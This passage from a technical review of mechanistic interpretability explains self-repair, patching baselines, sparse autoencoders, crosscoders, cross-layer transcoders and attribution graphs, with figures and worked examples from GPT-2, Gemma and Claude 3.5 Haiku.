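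Gradient-based estimates can be wrong about important components. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compared the gradient-based ranking of heads with the ranking from activation patching and found correlations ranging from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 in Gemma-2-2B. On the indirect-object task, one head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by the gradient estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes, moved the head up to 12th.

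The paper calls this a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues identified it as a previous-token head. If they are right, the head works by changing where the induction heads attend. The softmax in attention is highly nonlinear, which may be why a linear estimate is inaccurate here.

### Self-repair

The three mover heads have the largest positive direct effects on the correct answer in the indirect-object circuit. Yet when Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads in layers 9 to 11 compensated. They labelled eight of these backup heads. Four of the eight already behaved much like mover heads in the intact model, while the rest had more varied roles. The negative heads' effect on the correct answer also became less negative, and for the one in layer 10 it became positive.

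This is self-repair, the main reason that removing a component can mislead us about its role. A mover head has a large direct effect because path patching freezes the other heads, but a small total effect because those heads can compensate when they aren't frozen. The direct effect measures what the head contributes in normal operation, while the total effect measures how well the model performs without it.

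Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. But dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between attention layers in a model trained without it. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

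Some repair happens without any change in later blocks. Removing a head usually makes the final stream shorter, so normalisation divides everything that remains by a smaller number. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit difference of 4, and removing it shortens the stream by 5%. The remaining 3 grows to 3/0.95, or about 3.16. The loss is then 0.84 instead of 1, so normalisation alone repairs 16% of the damage. The share varies with the head and the prompt, and removal can also lengthen the stream and make the damage worse. The LayerNorm experiments by Baroni and colleagues suggest that the effect of normalisation is too large to ignore.

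Path patching does not fully avoid the problem, because everything after the receiver can respond in the last run. If the experimenter disrupts the connection from an inhibition head to a mover head in layer 9, heads in layers 10 and 11 may partly compensate, and the connection will look weaker than it is. Measuring the change at the receiver itself, such as the change in the mover head's attention to each name, avoids this.

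The order in which an automated search tests edges can also affect which ones it keeps. Suppose two edges each carry enough information for the model to answer correctly. ACDC tests one and deletes it because removing it makes no difference. The answer then depends on the other edge, so ACDC keeps that one. If one edge is a long skip and the other is part of a chain through neighbouring layers, the same model could appear to use either route.

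To look for missing backups, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results. Removing random heads or whole groups revealed little difference. But when they searched for the most revealing combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal made the logit difference in the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of its original value. The circuit therefore leaves out components that the model can use.

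### What to put in place of the original signal

Every test of this kind replaces the original signal with another, and the choice of replacement affects which edges seem to matter. In the made-up network, replacing the direct signal from block 1 to block 3 with zero lowers the output by 3. If block 1 writes 2 on average across the task, replacing the signal with that average lowers the output by only 1. If block 1 also writes 3 on the altered prompt, replacing the signal with that value doesn't change the output, and the edge is left out of the circuit.

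Setting a signal to zero removes everything it carries, including any constant part that later blocks rely on. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, so they replaced the signal with its average over sentences with three different names. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so an average over the task's own sentences would still carry the information that a name is repeated. Using that average could have made the long connections from the duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 look less important than they are.

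Using a signal from one altered prompt gives the experimenter more control. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small the start of a numerical range, such as "The organization estimates that 50-", and looked for heads that use the first number to predict the second. Disrupting the number with random noise picked out a head in layer 5 and another in layer 6. The probability that the model would continue with a number fell from 88.1% to 82.5% when one head's input was noised, and to 83.9% for the other. When the researchers substituted a different number, the probability hardly changed. The two heads probably help the model recognise that a number is present, but not which number it is. Substituting a different number therefore isolates connections that carry the number's value, while noise also reveals those that carry only the fact that a number is present.

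The choice also changes how well ACDC recovers known circuits. Conmy and colleagues scored it by roughly the chance that it ranks an edge from the circuit above one from outside it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two of their tests used transformers that the program Tracr had built to run a known algorithm.

| Task | Signals from altered prompts | Signals set to zero |
|---|---|---|
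| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Number above 17 | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Tracr: proportions in a list | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr: reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Altered prompts worked better for the trained language models, and zeros worked perfectly for the artificial ones. A likely reason is that zero represents the absence of a signal in a network compiled from a program, whereas a trained network rarely produces an all-zero signal. The choice of metric also affected the results. When ACDC was set to preserve the logit difference instead of the full output probabilities, its score on the indirect-object task fell to 0.589, and it never found the negative heads, because removing them improves the logit difference.

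In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to do without altered prompts. They collect gradients from many paraphrases of the same task, assuming that directions common to all of them reflect the task and the rest reflects wording. Across 12 tasks in two small models, their rankings were about as good as those of EAP and its variants, or better, and their ten highest-ranked heads for the indirect-object task all belonged to the known circuit. The evaluation still used altered prompts. The method ranks heads and MLP weight matrices, not the edges between them, so path patching or a similar test is still needed to show which connections skip layers.

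## Following one feature across many layers

Path patching and its faster relatives usually test connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. An analyst who wants to know what a connection carries needs smaller units, and the usual choice is the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE turns an activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f, then turns the list back into an approximation of x:

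f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c,

where E is the encoder matrix, D is the decoder matrix, and b and c are learned constants. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of D gives the direction of one feature.

Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. This makes circuits awkward to trace, because every later SAE relearns an early feature, and a single long-range connection can look like a chain of copies.

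*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which features 1 and 2 are present at five consecutive layers. MLPs in the third and fourth layers combine them into feature 3, which then persists. An ideal graph would have three nodes, but separate SAEs for each layer would find 13 features: five copies each of features 1 and 2, and three of feature 3. Most of the arrows between these 13 would only connect a feature to its own copy in the next layer.

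### How much carries over between neighbouring layers

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) measured how common these copies are by comparing the SAEs for neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small. Each of the 12 SAEs has 24,576 features. The researchers ran 10 million tokens through the model and calculated the correlation between the activations of each pair of features. They counted a feature as passed through if its correlation with a feature in the next layer was at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading descriptions of feature pairs and judging when the two meant the same thing.

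A feature for panic had a close copy at each of the first six layers. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, a share that rose to 80% in the later layers. The researchers looked for the missing features in the part of the next layer's activation that its SAE had failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. They suggest that the features may have split or merged. Some new features resembled logical combinations of old ones. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless a layer 1 feature for the Baltic region and another mainly for Estonian names were both active.

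These figures probably understate how much information carries over, because a correlation of 0.95 is a strict requirement and separately trained SAEs can divide the same information into features differently. The correlations also do not prove that one feature causes the next. When Balcells and colleagues removed individual features, those with higher correlations tended to have larger effects on their counterparts in the next layer, but the relationship was weak.

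Comparing feature directions takes less compute than correlating activations, but it misses many cases in which an MLP creates or changes a feature. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for cases in Pythia-160M where a feature already in the residual stream and a feature in the next MLP's output together predicted a third feature in the resulting stream. Removing the MLP feature changed the resulting feature by at least two standard deviations in 38,125 cases. In 88% of those cases, neither contributing feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the resulting feature. The share was 54% in a less complete test on Gemma 3 4B.

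The MLP features depended on what was already in the stream. Droste and colleagues removed the stream feature in each of 4,096 highly ranked pairs, and the MLP feature changed by at least two standard deviations in 92% of them. A search for similar directions can therefore find some copies but will miss many of the steps that produce new features. The full test covers only one layer of one small model.

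### One dictionary for every layer

Another way to avoid duplicates is to train a single SAE on the activations from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate training example. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, did this for eight language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Because the residual stream preserves information, they expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active for the rest of the forward pass.

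They found instead that a feature was often active at only one layer for a given token, but that this layer varied between tokens. For example, a feature might be active only at layer 4 for one word and only at layer 9 for another.

Lawson and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spread across layers by calculating the variance of the layer at which it was active, giving more weight to stronger activations. Over many tokens, the average variance for a single feature was 54–88% of the variance for all features combined, so the typical feature was active across a wide range of layers. For a single token, a feature's average variance was only about 1–10% of its variance over all tokens.

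Information may persist across layers even when a feature is active at only one. A multi-layer SAE uses the same direction for a feature at every layer, so if the direction representing the information gradually changes, different features may represent it at different depths. The researchers tried to correct for this with the tuned lens, a learned transformation that makes each layer's activations more like those of the final layer. Activity on individual tokens then spread over somewhat more layers, but the overall pattern remained.

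The SAE's limit on active features could also contribute. The encoder kept only the 32 largest activations for each vector, so a feature could remain in the residual stream but drop out of the top 32 when later blocks wrote stronger features.

### Features that several blocks build together

A feature can also span layers because several blocks each contribute part of it. Consider two neighbouring MLP blocks with input matrices R₁ and R₂, output matrices W₁ and W₂, and a non-linear function σ. Leaving out attention, normalisation and biases, they turn a stream x into

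x + W₁σ(R₁x) + W₂σ(R₂x + R₂W₁σ(R₁x)).

The product R₂W₁ contains the virtual weights from the first block to the second. If these are all zero, the result is

x + W₁σ(R₁x) + W₂σ(R₂x),

which is what a single wider block containing both sets of neurons would produce. Lindsey and colleagues describe the two layers as "almost parallel branches". A feature can then consist of a combination of neurons from both blocks, just as it can consist of several neurons within one block. This is called cross-layer superposition. It is most likely when a model has more layers than its computation has steps. An SAE trained on either MLP's output alone would find only part of the feature.

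Training the SAE on the residual stream is a partial remedy, because the stream adds the contributions together. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) gives this as one reason for studying the stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. An SAE at that point could still miss the part of a feature that later blocks add.

Joint construction differs from multi-step computation, in which a later block needs an intermediate feature that an earlier block produced. For example, to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might first write a feature for Texas and then use it to write one for Austin. A later block can also just amplify a feature that an earlier one wrote. The table compares the three cases for a feature F and two blocks, A and B.

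| Case | A writes | B writes | B writes if A's output is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint construction | 2 units of F | 2 units of F | 2 units of F |
| Amplification | 2 units of F | 2 units of F | Nothing |
| Multi-step computation | An intermediate feature | 4 units of F | Nothing |

Joint construction and amplification both give strengths of 2 after A and 4 after B, so an analyst has to intervene to tell them apart. In a multi-step computation, the intermediate feature and F should be separate nodes in the circuit. Merging them because they tend to be active together would hide a real step.

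Neighbouring layers in trained language models often don't work fully in parallel. Kim and Lim's experiments showed that what a layer writes can depend heavily on the layer just before it. But two blocks can build one feature in parallel and still depend on each other for a different feature.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder to find features that span layers. It is an SAE that reads and reconstructs several layers at once. If aₗ is the activation vector at layer l, then

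f = ReLU(Σₗ Eₗaₗ + b), âₗ = Dₗf + cₗ.

A feature has a single activation for each token, but it has a different decoder vector at each layer. The loss is

Σₗ ‖aₗ − âₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖Dₗᵢ‖,

where Dₗᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part is the reconstruction error and the second discourages large or numerous activations. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and decoder vectors of length 1, 0.5 and 0 at three layers adds 3λ to the loss.

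A multi-layer SAE identifies a feature by its direction. A crosscoder instead uses the tokens on which the feature is active, so the feature's direction can change between layers. Crosscoder variants differ in which layers each feature can read from and reconstruct.

| Variant | A feature reads | A feature reconstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | All the chosen layers | The same layers |
| Locally masked | A window of neighbouring layers | The same window |
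| Weakly causal | One layer | That layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal, such as a cross-layer transcoder | The stream at one layer | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Pre/post-MLP | The stream before an MLP | That stream and the MLP's output |

The acausal version can find shared structure, but its features are hard to use in a circuit because information from layer 15 can activate a feature that helps reconstruct layer 3, even though layer 15 cannot affect layer 3 in the network. The weakly causal version avoids this problem. If a feature read at layer 1 has a decoder vector at layer 10, and a layer 10 feature depends on it, the analyst can trace the influence directly to layer 1 without following a copy through every layer in between.

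Lawson and colleagues first tried a similar approach, joining the activations from all layers into one long vector, but abandoned it. Each feature had only one activation per token, so they could not plot how its activity changed with depth. They also doubted that one set of features should describe a token both in early layers, where the stream mostly represents the token itself, and in later layers, where attention has added information from the surrounding text.

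Crosscoders also require a lot of computation. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released weakly causal crosscoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, each covering only four layers. To save computation, they started from SAEs already trained on single layers. Joining these SAEs produced many duplicate features, so whenever they kept a feature from an early layer, they excluded its closest match in each later layer. They measured closeness by the virtual weight between the two features, which is the dot product of the early feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. They still list matching features across neighbouring layers as an open problem.

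### What crosscoders simplified

In their main experiment, Lindsey and colleagues compared an acausal crosscoder with a separate SAE for each layer of an 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss. It also needed far fewer active features to describe the whole model's activations equally well, which confirms that the separate SAEs had learned a lot of duplicate structure. However, training the crosscoder to the same loss took about twice as much computation at the largest scales they tested.

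For most features, the decoder vector was longest at one particular layer and shorter before and after it. Many features had substantial decoder vectors at most or all layers. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this is consistent with cross-layer superposition but also with amplification. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the same interpretation.

The features' directions were more stable than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even across layers where the decoder vectors remained long. A possible reason comes from the pre/post-MLP crosscoder, where some features were present only in the stream before the MLP, some only in the MLP's output, and some in both. Features present in both often had quite different directions in each. MLPs may therefore preserve what many features represent but write them in a new direction.

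An MLP can read a feature and write it back in a new direction, which complicates the search for long-range connections. If a late block reads the original direction, the signal reached it through the skip connections. If it reads the new direction, the signal has passed through an MLP, so the connection is not strictly long-range. A crosscoder can represent both signals with a single feature, so separating them requires path patching.

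The pre/post-MLP version can also show how an MLP forms new features. For example, one feature in the MLP's output was active on words expressing uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were features for individual words of this kind in particular contexts.

There is less evidence that crosscoders simplify whole circuits. The reduction from 13 nodes to three is a hypothetical example. Lindsey and colleagues report that causal crosscoders helped them simplify graphs of interacting features, but they present no measurements and say it is unclear how to validate the results. Barez and colleagues credit crosscoders with greatly reducing circuit complexity, citing the same preliminary work.

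### How many layers drive a crosscoder feature

In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature with long decoder vectors at many layers combines information from all of them. They used acausal crosscoders for four language models, each covering eight points in the residual stream of the middle layers.

They used two measures. Norm coherence is the sum of the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors divided by the longest one. With eight layers, it ranges from 1, when only one layer has a non-zero vector, to 8, when all the vectors have the same length. Functional coherence measures how much the feature's activation depends on each layer. The researchers set the crosscoder's input from layer l to zero and calculate

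Sₗ = average of |f − f₋ₗ| / f,

where f is the feature's normal activation and f₋ₗ is its activation without layer l. Functional coherence is the sum of Sₗ over all layers divided by the largest value. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80%, removing either of two others changes it by 40%, and the rest have no effect, the functional coherence is 1.6/0.8 = 2.

Norm coherence averaged more than 7, but functional coherence averaged only about 2. Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders mostly fail to find features that span layers.

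The result shows that decoder lengths are poor evidence that a feature draws on many layers, though the feature may still be present in more than one or two. If one block writes a feature and it persists, it is in the stream at every later layer, but the encoder needs to read it only once. Even a feature that several blocks build together is complete in the stream after the last of them. A weakly causal crosscoder would have a functional coherence of 1 by design, but this would not make it worse for tracing circuits.

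The proposed replacement, the fmxcoder, builds the encoder and decoder matrices for all layers from a smaller set of shared factors, whereas a standard crosscoder has independent matrices for every layer. Changing a feature's weights at one layer therefore also affects its weights at others. During training, the fmxcoder also hides each layer's input with 5% probability at each token but still has to reconstruct every layer, so a feature that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is hidden.

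Functional coherence in Pythia-410M roughly doubled when Demou and colleagues made both changes, but sharing factors alone did not increase it. Features with high functional coherence tended to represent concepts, such as US states and cities, while many with low coherence responded to digits or punctuation. A language model judge classified 3,319 of the fmxcoder's 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B as meaningful concepts, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder. The researchers caution that the judge did not always make this distinction reliably.

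They also tested how well individual features identified categories such as the topic of a news story. The table gives the average F1 score, which combines how many of the true cases a feature catches with how often its detections are correct (100 is perfect).

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Shared factors only | Shared factors and hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
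| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Shared factors account for the improvement in these scores, and hiding layers lowers the scores, so making features depend on more layers does not by itself make them better at identifying categories. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not use the features to trace circuits.

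### Training on what an earlier layer does not predict

Residualised SAEs keep a separate dictionary for each layer but remove the predictable part of the activation before training. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers and fit a linear map with a constant from each one to the next:

h₂ ≈ Ah₁ + c.

They then train the later SAE only on the remainder, h₂ − (Ah₁ + c), and add the prediction Ah₁ + c back to reconstruct the full activation. The map can follow a feature whose direction changes between layers, which a multi-layer SAE cannot do.

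The researchers applied this to layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B. The residualised SAEs recovered less of the variance in the original activations than standard SAEs did, but their features overlapped less. Replacing all four layers with residualised reconstructions also harmed the model's predictions less than using standard ones, when each SAE received activations from the unmodified model. With 320 active features per layer, the residualised reconstructions gave a prediction loss of 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the original model.

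In a more realistic test, the researchers replaced all the layers in the same run, so that each SAE received activations altered by earlier replacements. In Pythia, standard SAEs did better with very few active features, while residualised ones did better with 160 or 320. In Gemma 2 9B, residualised SAEs increased the loss by 0.74 to 1.09, about half as much as standard SAEs. But residualised SAEs were usually worse in a Pythia test that required removing a misleading association without losing useful information.

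The main difficulty for circuit analysis is that a later activation can be predictable even when the network has computed something new. If a feature for Dallas in one layer reliably leads to a feature for Texas in the next chosen layer, the linear map could learn to predict Texas from Dallas. The later SAE would then probably not represent Texas, even though it is a real intermediate step. Poduval and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger, non-linear predictor might remove information useful for interpretation, but a linear one can already do so.

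## Building an attribution graph with long-range edges

SAEs and crosscoders can show that a feature is present at several layers, but not what activated it or what it affected. An attribution graph records both for a single prompt. Its nodes include the features active on that prompt, the input tokens and the likely next tokens, and each edge gives one node's direct contribution to a later one. An edge can join features any number of layers apart. Most later work follows the procedure that Ameisen and colleagues developed from the method in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

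### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

MLP blocks are the main obstacle to building such a graph, because a non-linear block's output does not split into a separate contribution from each input. A transcoder addresses this by replacing the MLP's neurons. Training SAEs before and after the MLP does not solve the problem, because signals between the two sets of features still pass through the neurons.

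A per-layer transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of one MLP from that MLP's input. Leaving out constants, it computes

a = σ(Ex), ŷ = Da,

where x is the vector the MLP reads, E is the encoder matrix, a is the list of feature activations, D is the decoder matrix, and ŷ is the estimate of the MLP's true output y. The function σ sets weak activations to zero. A typical training loss, used in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, is

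‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on active features.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has the same kind of encoder, but each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. All the features read at layer l or earlier therefore help to predict the MLP output at layer l:

ŷₗ = Σₖ Dₖₗaₖ, for k = 1 to l,

where Dₖₗ holds the vectors that layer k's features write at layer l. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU for σ, which sets an activation to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. They train all the layers together to minimise

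Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c‖dₗᵢ‖aₗᵢ).

Here aₗᵢ is the activation of feature i at layer l, and dₗᵢ is the concatenation of all that feature's decoder vectors. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and c sets how quickly it rises. The penalty therefore approximates the number of active features.

This loss encourages sharing features between layers. Suppose two MLPs each write a vector of length 1. Two separate features with activations of 1 add 2 tanh(c) to the loss, which is 1.52 when c is 1. A single feature that writes both vectors has a joined decoder of length √2 and adds only 0.89. If both options predict the MLP outputs equally well, training will favour the shared feature, even if the original model computes the two outputs separately.

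The largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on a typical token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. CLTs take a lot of compute to train because, for a model with L layers, they have about L/2 times as many decoder parameters as PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor, and that training one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take more than 3,800 hours.

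### The replacement model

The replacement model is the original network with a CLT in place of its MLPs. At each layer, it computes the features from the current residual stream and substitutes their combined output for the MLP's. Attention works as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model with the largest CLT produced the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To make the test harder, the researchers used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

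Errors build up in this model because each layer's input includes the effects of earlier errors. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs. The local model reuses the saved patterns and divisors, and at every layer and token it adds an error term, which is the difference between the saved MLP output and the CLT's estimate.

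The local replacement model reproduces every activation and output of the original model on that prompt. It would do so even with a badly trained CLT, because the error terms would supply whatever the features missed. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the two models use the same steps. Testing that requires interventions.

Freezing attention and normalisation leaves the features' thresholds as the only non-linear steps. A feature's input before the threshold is then exactly the sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms, plus any constants. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. Error terms have their own nodes, with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

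### Computing an edge

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

Aₛₜ = aₛ Σₗ (Jₗdₛₗ) · eₜ,

where aₛ is the source's activation, dₛₗ is the vector it writes at layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. Jₗ is a matrix that carries a vector from layer l to the target's input through the skip connections, the frozen attention heads and the frozen normalisation. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's.

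Suppose a feature reads the stream at layer 3, has an activation of 2, and writes at layers 3, 4 and 5. The target reads the stream at layer 6.

| Layer where the source writes | Match with the target's encoder | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Total | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The graph shows a single edge of 1.4 from layer 3 to layer 6 but does not show which layer carried it. The edge would look the same whether the whole match of 0.7 came from layer 3 or layer 5, even though the original model computes differently in the two cases. In the first, the MLP in layer 3 wrote something that layer 6 used directly. In the second, the MLP in layer 5 wrote it, one layer before the target, and the CLT only predicted that output from the stream at layer 3. The length of an edge is therefore not a reliable measure of how far a signal travelled in the original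 model.

An analyst can recover the breakdown by saving the terms before summing them. Ameisen and colleagues also narrow down the layers by suppressing a feature's output over longer and longer ranges of layers and looking for where the effect on the answer stops growing. In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The features for "Analytics" acted mainly through features in layer 13 and above that promote the letters of the acronym, so the researchers expected the effect to level off before layer 13.

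One backward pass from a target gives the edges from all its sources, so building the graph takes one pass per target. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limits it by computing incoming edges for only the 7,500 most influential features.

### Direct and indirect paths

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three ways for one feature to influence another.

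| Path | What happens between source and target | How the graph shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-direct | The source's output stays in the stream at the same token until the target reads it | Part of one edge |
| Attention-direct | One or more attention heads carry the output, without activating another feature | Part of the same edge |
| Indirect | The source activates another feature, which affects the target | A chain of edges |

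The residual-direct part is the source's activation multiplied by the virtual weight between the two features. Only this part is strictly long-range, because attention heads transform what they carry. If the source and target are at different tokens, the whole edge is attention-direct.

Even a short edge can combine many attention paths. In a model with 12 heads per layer, there are three attention blocks between the MLP in layer 3 and the MLP in layer 6. A vector written by the first MLP can reach the second through the skip connection or any of the 12 heads at each block, which gives 13³ = 2,197 possible routes before counting token positions. The edge gives only the sum over these routes, so it doesn't show how much each one contributes.

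### Influence, pruning and path length

A short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering the same target, so that each target's incoming edges add up to 1. If M is the matrix of these normalised edges, the influence of every node on every other node, along paths of all lengths, is

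M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I.

In a made-up graph, an output logit receives 3 from feature B and −1 from feature A. B receives 2 from A and 2 from an error node, and A receives all its input from one token. After normalisation, the edges into the logit are 0.75 from B and 0.25 from A, and the edges into B are 0.5 each. A's influence on the logit is its direct edge plus its path through B: 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The token also has an influence of 0.625, and the error node has the remaining 0.375.

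The token's share, 0.625, is the graph's replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output comes from the input tokens rather than from errors. The token reaches the logit by a two-step path with strength 0.25 and a three-step path with strength 0.375, so the strength-weighted average path length is 2.6.

Influence scores ignore signs. In the example, A lowers the logit by 1 directly and raises it by 1.5 through B, so its net effect is only 0.5. A node can therefore score highly even if its paths largely cancel.

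Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the graph that remains. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues measure what pruning loses with a completeness score, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from tokens and features in the graph. Inputs from errors and pruned nodes lower the score. The table shows the results for another acronym prompt.

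| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers then manually group features that have similar roles. In the "DAG" graph, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this prompt. The published diagrams show these groups and leave out most of the remaining graph.

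### How cross-layer transcoders change the graph

Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs from a CLT and a set of PLTs for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million features in total. Across a set of short texts, switching from PLTs to a CLT improved the replacement and completeness scores more than any other change in method. The table gives their figures for two example prompts.

| | CLT | PLTs |
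|---|---|---|
| Average path length, for an analogy about capital cities | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score, for a sentence completed with "telephone" | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score, for the same sentence | 0.80 | 0.78 |

For the "telephone" sentence, the completeness scores are almost the same, so the CLT explains the inputs to important nodes only slightly better. Its replacement score is much higher, possibly because its paths are shorter and errors can enter at fewer steps.

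The paths are shorter partly because CLTs merge repeated amplification. The model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark", and the PLT graph for this prompt contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces them all with features in layer 1, each of which can write to many later layers. The residual stream grows in this model, and such amplification can keep a feature from fading as that happens.

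Merging these steps makes the graph easier to read, and the analyst can still trace the path if the PLT for one layer lacks a Copenhagen feature. But the PLT graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other, and the CLT graph omits this. If the original model works this way, the long edges from layer 1 have replaced real intermediate steps.

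In a later joint report with researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compared CLTs and PLTs on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. CLTs generally had moderately better replacement scores at the same sparsity, even with equal numbers of parameters. The researchers also tested PLTs with an added linear skip connection, which in principle lets a feature's output continue into later layers more efficiently. These skip PLTs predicted MLP outputs more accurately than ordinary PLTs, but their replacement scores on GPT-2 were no better. The report leaves open what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

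In a vision model, CLTs were no better overall than PLTs at replacing the MLPs. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) studied CLIP, which matches images to text. The model divides an image into patches and adds a classification token that summarises the whole image. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, replacing every MLP at every token lowered accuracy from 80.4% to 70.1% with PLTs and 68.9% with a CLT. Replacing the MLPs only at the classification token did not lower accuracy with either.

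The CLT's predictions of MLP outputs at patch tokens relied mostly on features from the same layer, while its predictions at the classification token used features from many earlier layers. In the final layer, removing the contribution of the highest-scoring source layer reduced accuracy to about 75%, while keeping only the top four source layers preserved accuracy. These tests show which features the CLT relies on, but they do not show that the original MLP read anything directly from those earlier layers.

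### Michael Jordan and basketball

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which it completes with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The graph has two main routes to the answer. In the first, the words "plays" and "sport" activate features that promote the names of sports in general, including football. In the second, features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities activate features related to basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

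The graph also has direct edges from the "Michael Jordan" group to the "basketball" logit. The group includes a feature in layer 1 that already recognises the two-word name, so these edges may span almost the whole depth of the model. They skip all the later MLP features, but attention heads must have carried the information because the name comes several tokens before the prediction.

The researchers tested the two routes by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other group, as expected if the routes run in parallel. Suppressing the intermediate basketball features also had a large effect, so the answer does not depend on the direct edges alone.

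This kind of graph includes only active features, so it omits some important connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features, which promote declining to answer. When a prompt names a familiar person, the "can't answer" features stay off, so a standard graph omits both them and the inhibitory edges leading to them. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

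### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have found the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

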